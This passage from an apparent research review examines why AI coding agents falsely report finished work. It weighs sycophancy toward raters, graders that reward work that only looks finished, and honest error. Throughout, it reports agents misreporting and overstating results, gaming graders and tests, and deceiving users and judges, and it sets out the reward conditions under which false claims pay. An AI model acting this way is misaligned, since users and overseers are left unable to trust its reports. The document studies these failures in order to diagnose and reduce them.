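Later work by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), *From Preference Data to Personalization*, complicates this view. They argue that not all agreement is sycophancy, because agreeing with a user who is right is good service. They graded responses in three preference datasets for how much each one validated the user, and recorded separately whether the user's claim deserved validation.

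The preference for agreement was weak. In the Anthropic data, annotators preferred the more validating response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%. In the rest, the two responses were equally validating. Without these ties, annotators chose the more validating response about 59% of the time. The share was also about 59% in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on chatbot answers, and about 52% in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. These figures are well below the 72% in the illustration, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

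The averages hide large differences between datasets, however. On moral and interpersonal claims that were invalid, the margin in favour of validating responses was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Raters' tendency to reward agreement with a mistaken user seems to depend heavily on who they are and what the developers ask them to do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer. The Chatbot Arena result fits that, though the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it. If the conjecture is right, training coding agents on the reactions of their own users would be especially prone to this bias.

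Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they sampled 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several responses, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

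No study in this group looked at work reports. We have decent evidence that raters somewhat prefer agreement and confidence, and some evidence that they favor true answers less when the truth is hard to recognize. It is plausible to infer from this that raters also prefer "done" to an honest account of a failed job, but these studies did not test it.

### Training that makes wrong work more convincing

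Preference data can show that an incentive exists. To show that models respond to it, researchers have to train them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models and asked people to judge their outputs before and after training. On one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After the model was trained against a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although its accuracy barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted its answer 46.7% of the time before training and 70.2% after. Models on this task had learned, among other things, to defend wrong answers with selective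 or invented evidence.

On the other task, the model wrote programs, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one. They could write their own tests and run the code, and they earned more for correct judgments. Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, again with little change in correctness. The students' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and they accepted wrong programs 18.3 percentage points more often. The trained model's programs were harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for, and could pass the students' tests while being partly wrong.

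The programming result is limited evidence for this view. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model for code, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This was a reasonable stand-in, since the students wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average and the automatic reward agreed with human judgments almost as well as the humans agreed with each other. But the misleading programs therefore resulted from an automated grader that checked too little, which supports the second explanation, about graders, at least as much as this one. The passage task is better evidence about human approval. In that task, the model wrote an argument for its own answer, which is also more like a work report than a program is.

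*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes the experiment that most resembles a coding agent's situation. Researchers trained a travel-booking chatbot whose booking tool returned an error. The user could not see the tool calls and so would not immediately notice if the chatbot falsely claimed that the booking had succeeded. Reinforcement learning on user feedback taught the chatbot to make that claim. Sometimes, after a booking failed, it instead tried to steer the user away from booking. The false claim is an overclaim in the strict sense because the tool's output contradicted it. The researchers chose this setting because they expected problems there, so the result shows that the mechanism works, but not how often it operates in commercial training.

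In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it was excessively flattering and agreeable. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed such problems to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. A thumbs-up is one such signal. Lang and colleagues had already used ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as an example of feedback from people who see only part of the work. Users rated answers without seeing the web pages the model had read, and OpenAI's privacy policy let the company train on their feedback. The GPT-4o episode involved flattery rather than false reports of work, but it shows that a large developer can give too much weight to what users like in the moment and correct this only after release.

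### Objections and replies

Agents overclaimed to Smyth and colleagues although no one had stated a view for them to echo, so echoing the user can't fully explain overclaiming. This is at most a weak objection to the approval view, which concerns what people like to hear, whether or not they have said it first.

Automated scoring is a bigger problem for this view. Much of a coding agent's training relies on tests, and people's preference for good news doesn't affect whether a test passes. Shapira and colleagues similarly argue that when the reward is supposed to track correctness directly, as with unit tests, a reward that favours bad outcomes indicates a badly specified test rather than biased raters. If tests supply most of an agent's rewards, it has had relatively few chances to learn what people like.

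But a test that doesn't check the model's report can't correct it either, so if a model learns to give good news while training as a chatbot, the habit could survive many rounds of coding tasks. Human preferences can also re-enter training through language models that act as graders. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on grading rubrics that emphasized values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and compared it with models trained on matching rubrics that played these values down. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points more common with the rubrics that emphasized these values. The effect was small, and the researchers had searched for values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Experiments where what the user wants conflicts with what the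 grader rewards test the approval view more directly, as do experiments that vary the pressure in the prompt.

Sycophancy also appears too early in training for RLHF to be its only source. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and some forms increased during that training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of models from five families, from the base model onwards, on multiple-choice questions. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, more so when they came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Giving in to a user who objects was largely absent from base models but present in every later version.

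Even that second behaviour appeared before preference training, after fine-tuning on examples. In the Tülu 3 family it was worst at that stage and preference training reduced it, while in the OLMo 2 family it grew at every stage. This weakens the claim that raters' choices are the main cause, but human approval could still have contributed. Other models wrote most of Tülu 3's examples, and if those models were trained on human ratings, their examples could have taught Tülu 3 the same behaviour. Yao and colleagues can't identify what caused it. Their main experiments also covered only small models that answered with a single letter, which is a very different task from summarizing hours of work as an agent.

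The most practically important objection is that false reports make people angry when they find out. The developer with the missing database tables was pleased only briefly. If AI developers train agents on what users do and write over a whole session, that anger should count against the false report, and agents should learn to report good news only when it is true.

The reply is that most people give feedback before they discover that a report is false. A paid rater moves on to the next comparison and never has to run the software. A user may approve a change today and find the bug a month later, when nobody connects it to the report. In the rater illustration, the 37.5% threshold applies to the share of people who discover the falsehood before they give their verdict. None of the studies above measures this share for coding agents.

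Some evidence suggests that the timing of feedback matters. *RLHS* (2025) describes a version of RLHF in which evaluators see a simulation of what happens next before they rate a chatbot's advice. Across three consultancy tasks and experiments with people, the resulting advice was significantly more useful than advice from a model trained on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied. This suggests that immediate feedback is not a good guide to how the advice turns out.

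Even feedback that arrives after discovery may teach the wrong lesson. The learned scores depend on how strongly raters prefer one response to another, so a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose raters prefer nine of ten false reports to an admission of failure 60% of the time, but reject the tenth, a blatant one, 99% of the time. On average, the false reports score lower than the admissions. But a reward model that can tell the ten apart penalizes the blatant one and still rewards the other nine, so the agent learns to avoid the kind of false report that people catch. The programs in Wen and colleagues' study changed similarly, with fewer of the errors that evaluators look for and no real gain in correctness.

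## The view that graders reward work that looks finished

The second explanation is that a grader may be unable to tell finished work from a claim that the work is finished, even if the grader has no preference for good news and cares only about whether the agent finished the task. Reinforcement learning then makes both more likely, and making the claim takes far less effort than finishing the work. Ryan Greenblatt argued for this view in April 2026 in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a Redwood Research essay based mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Smyth and colleagues later used OverclaimBench to measure the tendency he describes.

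### What Greenblatt saw

On large tasks with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 regularly failed to do everything Greenblatt had asked for and then claimed to have finished. Its closing message often listed at length what it had done, sometimes with checkmarks, and left out or played down what was missing. On a small research project reproducing a published paper, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. These were typically the harder parts, where it was more likely to fail and where a program couldn't easily check the result. Opus 4.6 did better, but Greenblatt attributes most of the improvement to its larger context window.

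In one case, he had an agent set up new development machines with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent told him only that the task was done. He found the problem when he started using the machines.

In his most detailed example, he asked Opus 4.5 to refactor a Python project, which means restructuring its existing code. He wanted the code to be asynchronous, so that the program could set one operation aside and work on another, and he wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points. The agent wrote a plan that stated these goals clearly and called for testing. It then added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program calling the old ones. It implemented none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed, because the code they ran hadn't changed.

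The agent's report called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions "for backward compatibility". Nothing in that description is false, but it makes an unfinished job sound like a design decision. When Greenblatt explicitly told the agent to remove the old versions, it did only part of the removal and again didn't mention what was left.

Greenblatt also noticed that agents tended to avoid tests that might expose a flaw. They favoured narrow tests that they were likely to pass, rather than tests of the whole program. He almost never saw an agent say unprompted that it might have done a poor job.

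His experience with AI reviewers is the part most relevant to training, because a model reviewing finished work does much the same job as one grading training sessions. The reviewers assessed straightforward work reasonably well. On harder projects, the agents' write-ups sometimes convinced them that failed work had succeeded, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact type of cheating involved. Runs in which an agent cheated and overstated its results accomplished less but looked better, so a grader that made the same mistake during training would score them higher than the runs that accomplished more.

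### A mix of habits

Greenblatt tentatively concludes that the models have a fairly general tendency to seek apparent success. He suspects that much or most of this behaviour comes from "a kludge of motivations that perform well in training", meaning an untidy collection of habits that each earned reward. He doesn't think the models have one coherent goal of looking successful.

The refactoring job shows how such habits could combine. Greenblatt guesses that training had punished the model for changing existing tests, a common way to cheat, and for causing tests to fail. Either penalty would give the model a reason to leave the old functions in place. Moving the tests to the new functions would also have made any failures in those functions more obvious. The agent could have produced work that looked complete without planning to deceive anyone.

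He doesn't describe the behaviour as sabotage. He has not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, although he has often found their output on very hard tasks extremely misleading. He expects the main cause to be poor incentives in reinforcement learning, created by how developers grade tasks that are hard to check.

This is one person's experience with an unusual workload. Greenblatt often gives agents very difficult tasks outside ordinary software engineering and lets them run unsupervised for a long time. He expects people who work closely with an agent on typical software tasks to see much less of this. He acknowledges that he is guessing about motives and that some of his examples may reflect a lack of ability. The only rate he gives is a remark that Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on some kinds of task.

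His comparison between developers also doesn't fit later measurements well. Some people had told him that overselling was less of a problem in OpenAI's Codex, and he suggests that Anthropic may have trained Claude more heavily on tasks that are hard to grade. But in the OverclaimBench file reviews, the three GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete runs, compared with 73.0% for the three Claude models. OverclaimBench tested newer models on a different kind of task, so the reports he heard may have been accurate at the time, but they are weak evidence about how either company grades its models.

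### When a false claim pays

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows when a grader's mistakes would favour false reports. Suppose that an agent has failed at a task and can either claim success or admit the failure. A false claim earns a reward of 1 if the grader believes it and −c if the grader catches it, which happens with probability d. An admission earns a. On average, the false claim earns

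(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−c) = 1 − d(1 + c)

This is more than a whenever

d < (1 − a) / (1 + c)

With a = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.47, so the false claim earns more on average unless the grader catches at least about 47% of such claims.

| Reward for an admission (a) | Penalty for a caught claim (c) | A false claim pays if the grader catches fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 47% |
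| 0.3 | 0 | 70% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 23% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 20% |

The third row describes a grader that gives no reward for failed work, however the agent reports it. A false claim of success earns the same as an admission of failure if the grader catches it and the full reward if the grader doesn't, so the agent can expect to gain from false claims unless the grader catches every one. Developers can reduce the share that the grader must catch by penalizing false claims or rewarding admissions. But they can't raise the reward for admissions very far, because an agent that earns nearly as much for giving up as for succeeding has little reason to attempt hard work.

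An agent can learn to write false reports without access to any of these numbers. It only has to write one occasionally, because training makes whatever scored well more likely. The effect could be especially strong on a task that the agent never completes. Every attempt fails, so any difference in reward between attempts must come from how they look to the grader.

### Hard, tedious and hard-to-check work

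The calculation so far assumes the agent has already failed. But Greenblatt's agents often seemed to skip work they could have done, so we also need to compare doing the work with claiming to have done it.

Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability p. The agent earns 1 if it succeeds; if it fails, the agent admits this and earns a. Either way, the agent loses k by carrying on, for example through a penalty for long sessions. The honest attempt then earns p + (1 − p)a − k on average. The table keeps a = 0.3 and c = 0.5, and each row after the first changes one number.

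| Task | Chance of success (p) | Cost of the work (k) | Chance of being caught (d) | Honest attempt earns | False claim earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Tedious | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Hard to check | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

On the easy task, the honest attempt earns far more than the false claim, so training on many such tasks would produce an agent that does its work. On each of the other three, the false claim earns more. Smyth and colleagues make the same argument without numbers, saying that as tasks become more difficult or tedious, doing the work takes more effort, while claiming to have done it still takes little.

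Greenblatt suggests two reasons why training might have discouraged models from continuing to work. Developers may have penalized long sessions directly, or the training harness may have handled compaction badly or not at all, so that a session that outgrew the context window was cut off and counted as a failure. The second reason fits his observation that Opus 4.5 often finished just before it filled its context window. It fits Opus 4.6 less well, because that model tended to stop after perhaps 500,000 to 700,000 tokens of a million-token window. A habit learned under a shorter limit could explain both models' behavior, but Greenblatt can't see how Anthropic trained either one.

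Other work gives the general idea some support. Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in which training on short sessions led agents to stop early even when they had room to continue. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu gives a practitioner's account, without figures, of a similar pattern seen while training and testing large coding agents. The agents guessed which tests the grader would run, wrote a couple of easy ones, and declared the task finished once those passed, without covering unusual inputs or meeting the real requirement. Fu notes that these agents didn't tamper with tests or exploit a loophole, so monitoring for cheating would not have caught them.

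Rewards for stopping early explain why the model Greenblatt observed rushed to finish, but not why it didn't say so. He worries less about the rush than about the model never disclosing it. This view can explain the omission only if graders also score a report that admits unfinished work below one that doesn't mention it.

### Fooled graders and untested habits

Smyth and colleagues distinguish two ways training could have produced the false reports they measured. One is *specification gaming*, in which the agent satisfies the grader without achieving what the developers wanted. For example, an agent in training might have skipped some files, claimed to have read them all, and received full marks from a grader that didn't check.

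In *goal misgeneralization*, the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose every folder in training was small enough for the agent to read in full, so "I reviewed every file" was true whenever the agent wrote it. The developers wanted the agent to learn to read everything and then report accurately. But an agent that had only learned to finish a review with that sentence would have behaved the same way and earned the same rewards. The difference would appear only when a user gave it a folder so large that it stopped partway through but still claimed to have reviewed every file.

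The training records would help distinguish the two accounts, but outsiders can't see them. The records should contain false reports that earned high scores if specification gaming is responsible, but might contain none if goal misgeneralization is responsible.

They also need different fixes. Better checking would address specification gaming but not goal misgeneralization, because in that case the grader had nothing to catch. To fix the latter, developers would have to add tasks where an agent can claim to have done the work without doing it. Greenblatt is unsure how much of the problem would remain if developers perfected the incentives on the tasks they already use.

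A third possible cause is how developers assign credit. Many training methods give a whole session one score, which can reinforce false statements that did nothing to earn it. Smyth and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the grader reads the full transcript. Of the methods they cite, WebRL uses the full transcript but returns a single score, while AgentPRM scores individual steps. A single score rewards false reports when the rest of the session looks good, though it doesn't inherently favour them.

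### Evidence from training

The most direct evidence is OpenAI's own diagnosis of o3, a reasoning model released in 2025 that made false claims about actions it had taken. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 attributes these claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI can judge this far better than outsiders because it can inspect its own graders and the sessions they scored. It also acted on the diagnosis by changing what it rewarded in later training. But this explanation is not a published experiment, and o3 is several generations old.

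*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives a clearer example of the mechanism, in a model that wasn't reporting on its own work. The Qwen Team trained the model to simulate the computer systems that agents use. Given an agent's command, it had to predict what the computer would return. A language model scored each prediction on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and consistency, and these scores supplied most of the reward.

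The simulator learned to insert praise for itself into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both behaviors raised its score without making the simulation more accurate. In response, the team scored some predictions with a program that the wording couldn't influence, and instructed the judge to require exact matches wherever the correct output was predictable.

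This is almost exactly what the grader view predicts. During reinforcement learning, the simulator learned to give assurances of success because they earned reward, even though nobody had asked it to please anyone and the judge was supposed to assess accuracy. However, the Qwen Team doesn't report how often this happened or how much reward it earned. A coding agent's report also differs from simulated computer output because a grader could compare the report with the agent's transcript.

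Yang and colleagues mention a similar case in which an AI assistant trained with a method called SALMON appended evaluations declaring its own answers helpful or perfect. But they also mention that when other researchers submitted the same persuasive text in answer to every question, with no information about the task, it won less than 1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. More structured attacks did much better. Unsupported praise evidently doesn't fool every judge, though an agent that has done most of a job has plenty of real work to support its claims.

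Training might also spread a habit beyond the tasks where the model learned it. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). According to Smyth and colleagues' summary, models that learned reward hacking in coding tasks from a developer's real training went on to misbehave much more broadly. Standard RLHF safety training removed the misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but not in tests where the model acted as an agent.

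If false reporting spreads the same way, a model could learn it on a minority of badly graded tasks and carry it into ordinary ones. It could also seem honest in conversation while misreporting its work. But MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking rather than false reporting, so this remains an analogy.

### Judges and confident closings

The grader view assumes that graders often believe false claims. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested whether language models do.

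Most of the sessions came from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telephone companies. A program checks whether the database ends up in the correct state, so the outcome doesn't depend on anything the agent writes. Of 9,876 sessions with eight families of models, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's closing message. The agent claimed success in 35.6% of them, as in "your refund has been processed". It said it couldn't finish or handed the customer to someone else in 43.5%. The rest were ambiguous.

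Advani calls the first group "false success", but some of these messages may have been honest. The group would also include an agent that refunded the wrong amount and then wrote that it had processed the refund.

Advani then gave five language models 295 of the sessions and asked them to judge whether the agent had completed its task. Each judge was scored on how often it rated a randomly chosen false success as more doubtful than a randomly chosen real one, so a perfect judge would score 1 and random guessing would score about 0.5. The best combination of judge and instructions scored 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agent never had, didn't improve on this.

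A second comparison, more directly relevant to training, paired failed sessions in which the agent claimed success with failed sessions in which it admitted failure. The judges considered the false claim more doubtful than the admission only 18% to 30% of the time, depending on the judge and the instructions. If such a judge supplied the reward, an agent that lied would usually score higher than one that told the truth.

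In a preliminary test, Advani also rewrote admissions of failure in the style of confident completions. The rest of the session stayed the same, which makes this test the cleanest evidence in the study. The rewriting changed the judges' verdicts in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

Confident language can't be the only reason the judges did badly. Their best score, 0.64, came from sessions with the closing message removed, and they still did poorly when Advani removed everything the agent had written. In a second set of tasks, AppWorld, agents reported their status through a database entry and wrote no closing message. The judges did no better than chance there, apparently because they took long sequences of actions as a sign of success.

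Advani tested the judges as monitors and did not train a model on their scores. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer ones may be much harder to fool when they have the transcript and a specific question. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model in September 2026, work reports with the preceding records and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 59.71% of them. Their detector, which gives the same model a structured set of checks, found 86.98%, as noted earlier.

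Both figures are above the 47% threshold in the first illustration. If a developer graded reports this way, with those rewards and penalties, false claims would lower an agent's reward on average. But the agents that wrote these reports hadn't been trained against the detector, and Yang and colleagues warn that such training may teach agents to evade an imperfect detector.

A grader cannot always trust the transcript either. In 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, investigated the incident and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, according to Smyth and colleagues.

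### Does the problem grow with difficulty?

If false claims are rewarded most when the work is hard, they should be more common on harder tasks. The most relevant evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside AI companies, with participation from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes its statement that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". Secure AI Now's newsletter summary, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, puts the share of successful runs on those tasks that involved cheating at 16%. According to Smyth and colleagues, METR found more cheating on its hardest tasks than on others, and documented agents that fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly.

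This fits the prediction, but cheating differs from false reporting. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute says that its use of the word "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive, but warns that cheating could mislead users when success is hard to verify.

The AppWorld results seem to contradict the prediction. Agents in AppWorld handle personal tasks such as shopping, payments and music by writing code. When they finish, they can record success or failure, and a program then checks whether they succeeded. Advani examined 1,879 failed sessions with a recorded status and found that the agent had recorded success in 75.8% of them. The rate was 88.2% for the easiest tasks, 76.0% for medium difficulty and 70.1% for the hardest.

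These percentages, however, are shares of failures. Agents presumably fail more often on hard tasks, so false claims could still make up a larger share of all attempts there. An agent that fails an easy task may also be more likely to believe it succeeded, because it misunderstood the task or missed an error. Advani found that on easy tasks, agents claimed success after an average of 23 calls to the apps and recorded a failure after 37. On the hardest tasks, they made false claims after an average of 51 calls and admitted failure after 34.

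The models were also old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani used only the two agent designs that ever recorded a failure. The result shows that difficulty alone doesn't reliably predict when an agent will admit that it failed, but it doesn't refute the grader view.

How easily others can check the work may matter more. In AppWorld, agents falsely recorded success in 94.5% of failures on Spotify tasks, which mostly involve looking things up, and in 65.2% on Amazon tasks, where a missing order is harder to hide. In tau2-bench's telephone-company tasks, a simulated customer could verify the result independently, and only 3% of failures ended in a false claim. Nearly half did in the airline and shop tasks, where the customer couldn't verify the result. This pattern is consistent with agents having learned when a false claim is likely to be caught, but also with customers correcting agents'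 honest mistakes before the session ends. Advani warns that the telephone result comes from a single domain with only 15 false claims.

### The missing experiment

No public experiment isolates graders as the cause of false work reports. Smyth and colleagues say that testing this was beyond the scope of their study. Yang and colleagues treat the idea that current rewards favour completion over faithful reporting as an untested hypothesis. In the closest experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for writing programs that passed two simple tests, and the models learned to write programs that misled human evaluators. The experiment didn't examine any reports.

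Yang and colleagues propose testing graders by pairing the records of one session with three reports: one that overstates the work, one that describes it accurately and one that hedges too much. A good grader should give all three the same score for the task but different scores for reporting. The overcautious report matters because a grader that only punishes false claims would encourage agents to leave things out. If developers ran this test on the graders they use in training, they could estimate a, c and d directly instead of inventing them.

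For now, the evidence is indirect. OpenAI blamed its graders for o3's false claims, training with a judge led the Qwen simulator to praise itself, and Advani's judges rated confident failures above honest ones. These results come from different companies and kinds of task, so they are unlikely to share a flaw. They show that the mechanism is real, but not how much of the over-reporting in today's coding agents it produces.

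A more specific objection is that a false summary doesn't raise the score when developers grade the work with tests, which don't evaluate the summary. In the illustration, the false claim and the admission would then get the same score.

One reply is that tests don't cover everything. Greenblatt saw the most skipping and overselling on work that a program couldn't easily check, where developers have to rely on other graders. He would expect less of it on typical software tasks. But Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in over a third of reports from everyday software sessions. The view can explain those claims only if skipping and overselling spread from badly graded tasks to ordinary ones, as reward hacking did in the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues.

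Tests could also encourage false reports even if nobody grades the reports. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent runs 100 sessions, and sessions are rewarded only when the tests pass. The tests pass in 60 sessions, and the agent ends all of those with "done". In the 40 where the tests fail, it ends 20 with "done" and 20 by admitting failure. So 60 of the 80 sessions that ended with "done" are rewarded, and none of the 20 that ended with an admission are. Training that reinforces whole sessions could therefore make "done" more likely in general, even though every score was correct.

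Training doesn't have to produce a model that always writes "done". A model that learned to match its closing message to the test results would get the same reward, and a capable model has all the information it needs to do that. But the reward doesn't favour either model, so the outcome would depend on what the model had learned before, including from the examples it imitated and from any training on human approval.

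## The view that agents make honest mistakes about their own work

The third explanation is that agents mostly report what they have some reason to believe, but the reason is often bad. For example, an agent sees a test pass and infers that the feature works, or it relies on a summary that left out an early failure. Such mistakes could produce false reports even if no person preferred good news and no grader ever rewarded a false claim. Nobody doubts that this happens sometimes, but people disagree about how much over-reporting it explains. The answer depends largely on whether agents know that a report is wrong when they write it.

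### What the false claims get wrong

Yang and colleagues compared 339 disputed claims with the records of the sessions and sorted them by what had gone wrong.

| What the agent got wrong | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", when some of the page's controls had not changed |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | "All clean", when the agent had seen only a line showing that the check ran |
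| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | A possible cause of silent audio, reported as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | A fix reported as part of a merge that took place before the fix existed |

Some claims belong to two categories, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

The agents had usually done real work when they overstated their success. In 110 of the overstatements, the agent claimed to have finished something when a required part was missing. In 71, it promised that the code would handle a situation that the code didn't handle. In 56, it treated an intermediate result, such as an edit or a limited test, as proof that the feature worked. For example, one agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to run inside. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it should start normally.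 When the user tried it, it hung.

Another agent had to deliver changes to a pull request, which is a proposal to merge one branch of a project's code into another. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed the result and wrote "Done." But the pull request drew on a contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to the main repository. After the user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts, the agent pushed again under the branch name it expected, saw that the pull request hadn't changed, and eventually worked out that it had been using the wrong repository. It presumably wouldn't have needed to search for the problem if it had known all along that the changes were in the wrong place.

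The "deployed and healthy" service described earlier is a similar case. The health check was genuine, but its output named an older version, so the agent had good evidence about the wrong version. A tired engineer could easily have made the same mistake.

Only 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%) misstated whether or when the agent had done something, or what that action had changed. Even these could involve partial work. One agent said it had added a tooltip, a small pop-up explanation, in seven places, but in one of them it had imported the tooltip code and never displayed the tooltip.

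This pattern fits honest error well, but the sample may exaggerate the fit. Every case began with a user who noticed a problem, and users are more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a file the agent never opened. The taxonomy also has no category for reports that omit a gap in the work, because the researchers classified explicit claims. And a claim that goes beyond the evidence looks the same in the records whether or not the agent believed it.

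### Information that never reaches the report

Some reports may be wrong because the agent no longer has the facts. When a harness compacts a long session, the summary might include "all tests pass" but omit that one test had been switched off, or that the agent changed the code afterwards. An agent that trusted the summary would repeat a false statement in good faith. It is unclear how many false reports start this way. Compaction can't be the main cause in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, because every folder fitted in the context window.

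A model can also lose access to its earlier reasoning. In April 2025, Transluce's *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* reported that o3 claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so, then defended the claim when users questioned it. One of Transluce's hypotheses was that the model could no longer see the reasoning behind its earlier answers, because OpenAI's system discarded that reasoning between turns. If so, when a user asked how o3 had reached a result, the model no longer had that information and made up a plausible account. But o3 was an early reasoning model, and the hypothesis explains its false defence better than its first false claim, which it made while it still had its reasoning. Coding harnesses also keep the commands and their outputs in the prompt, so an agent that says it ran the tests can usually check whether it did.

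Some of o3's false claims were so useless that it is hard to see what reward they could have earned. It told one user that it had needed a whole weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds and the user would have preferred the true figure. A person who had done the same work might well have mentioned a weekend, and models learn to write by predicting what people write. People tend to write work reports when the work is finished, and usually say in them that it is. A model could imitate such a report without checking whether each sentence is true of its own session.

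Errors can also pass from one agent to another. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent was investigating why an application played no sound. Another agent, asked to assess the problem, suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. The main agent told the user that this component "doesn't carry audio data", as though it had established the cause. No observation had identified that component as the cause, and later tests didn't either. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims without verifying them. In his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt describes agents that were wrong about something important, apparently because another agent's output had misled them.

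In these cases the main agent is passing on bad information, but that doesn't explain how the information became wrong. If a subagent skipped half its files and reported a full review, the main agent's report may be an honest mistake while the subagent's isn't. In the audio case, the main agent itself dropped the word "might" from the information it received.

### Confident guesses

The loss of that "might" is typical of how models handle uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that common scoring rules teach models to guess. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance. It therefore scores best by always guessing, however small p is. They argue that most widely used benchmarks score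 answers in roughly this way.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering and scores better by saying it doesn't know.

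Kalai and colleagues were writing about factual questions, but an agent reporting on its work faces the same choice. If it thinks its fix probably works, it can write "this fixes the bug" or "I think this fixes the bug, but I haven't confirmed it". If training has taught it to give its best guess without mentioning doubt, it will often write the first. This is less serious than claiming success after a known failure, because the agent thinks its claim is probably true. The overstatement still comes from how developers score models, so this part of the honest-mistake view overlaps with the view that graders are responsible.

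There is good evidence that agents greatly overestimate their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. They then asked separate agents, each running the model that had done the work, to estimate the probability of success. These assessors could read the project but not the test results. Some saw part of a session, and others saw only the finished code change.

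| Model | Tasks it solved | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | From the finished change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates based on the finished change are 34 to 55 percentage points too high. They also barely distinguish successful changes from failed ones. In a random pair of one successful and one failed change, the assessors rated the successful one higher 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

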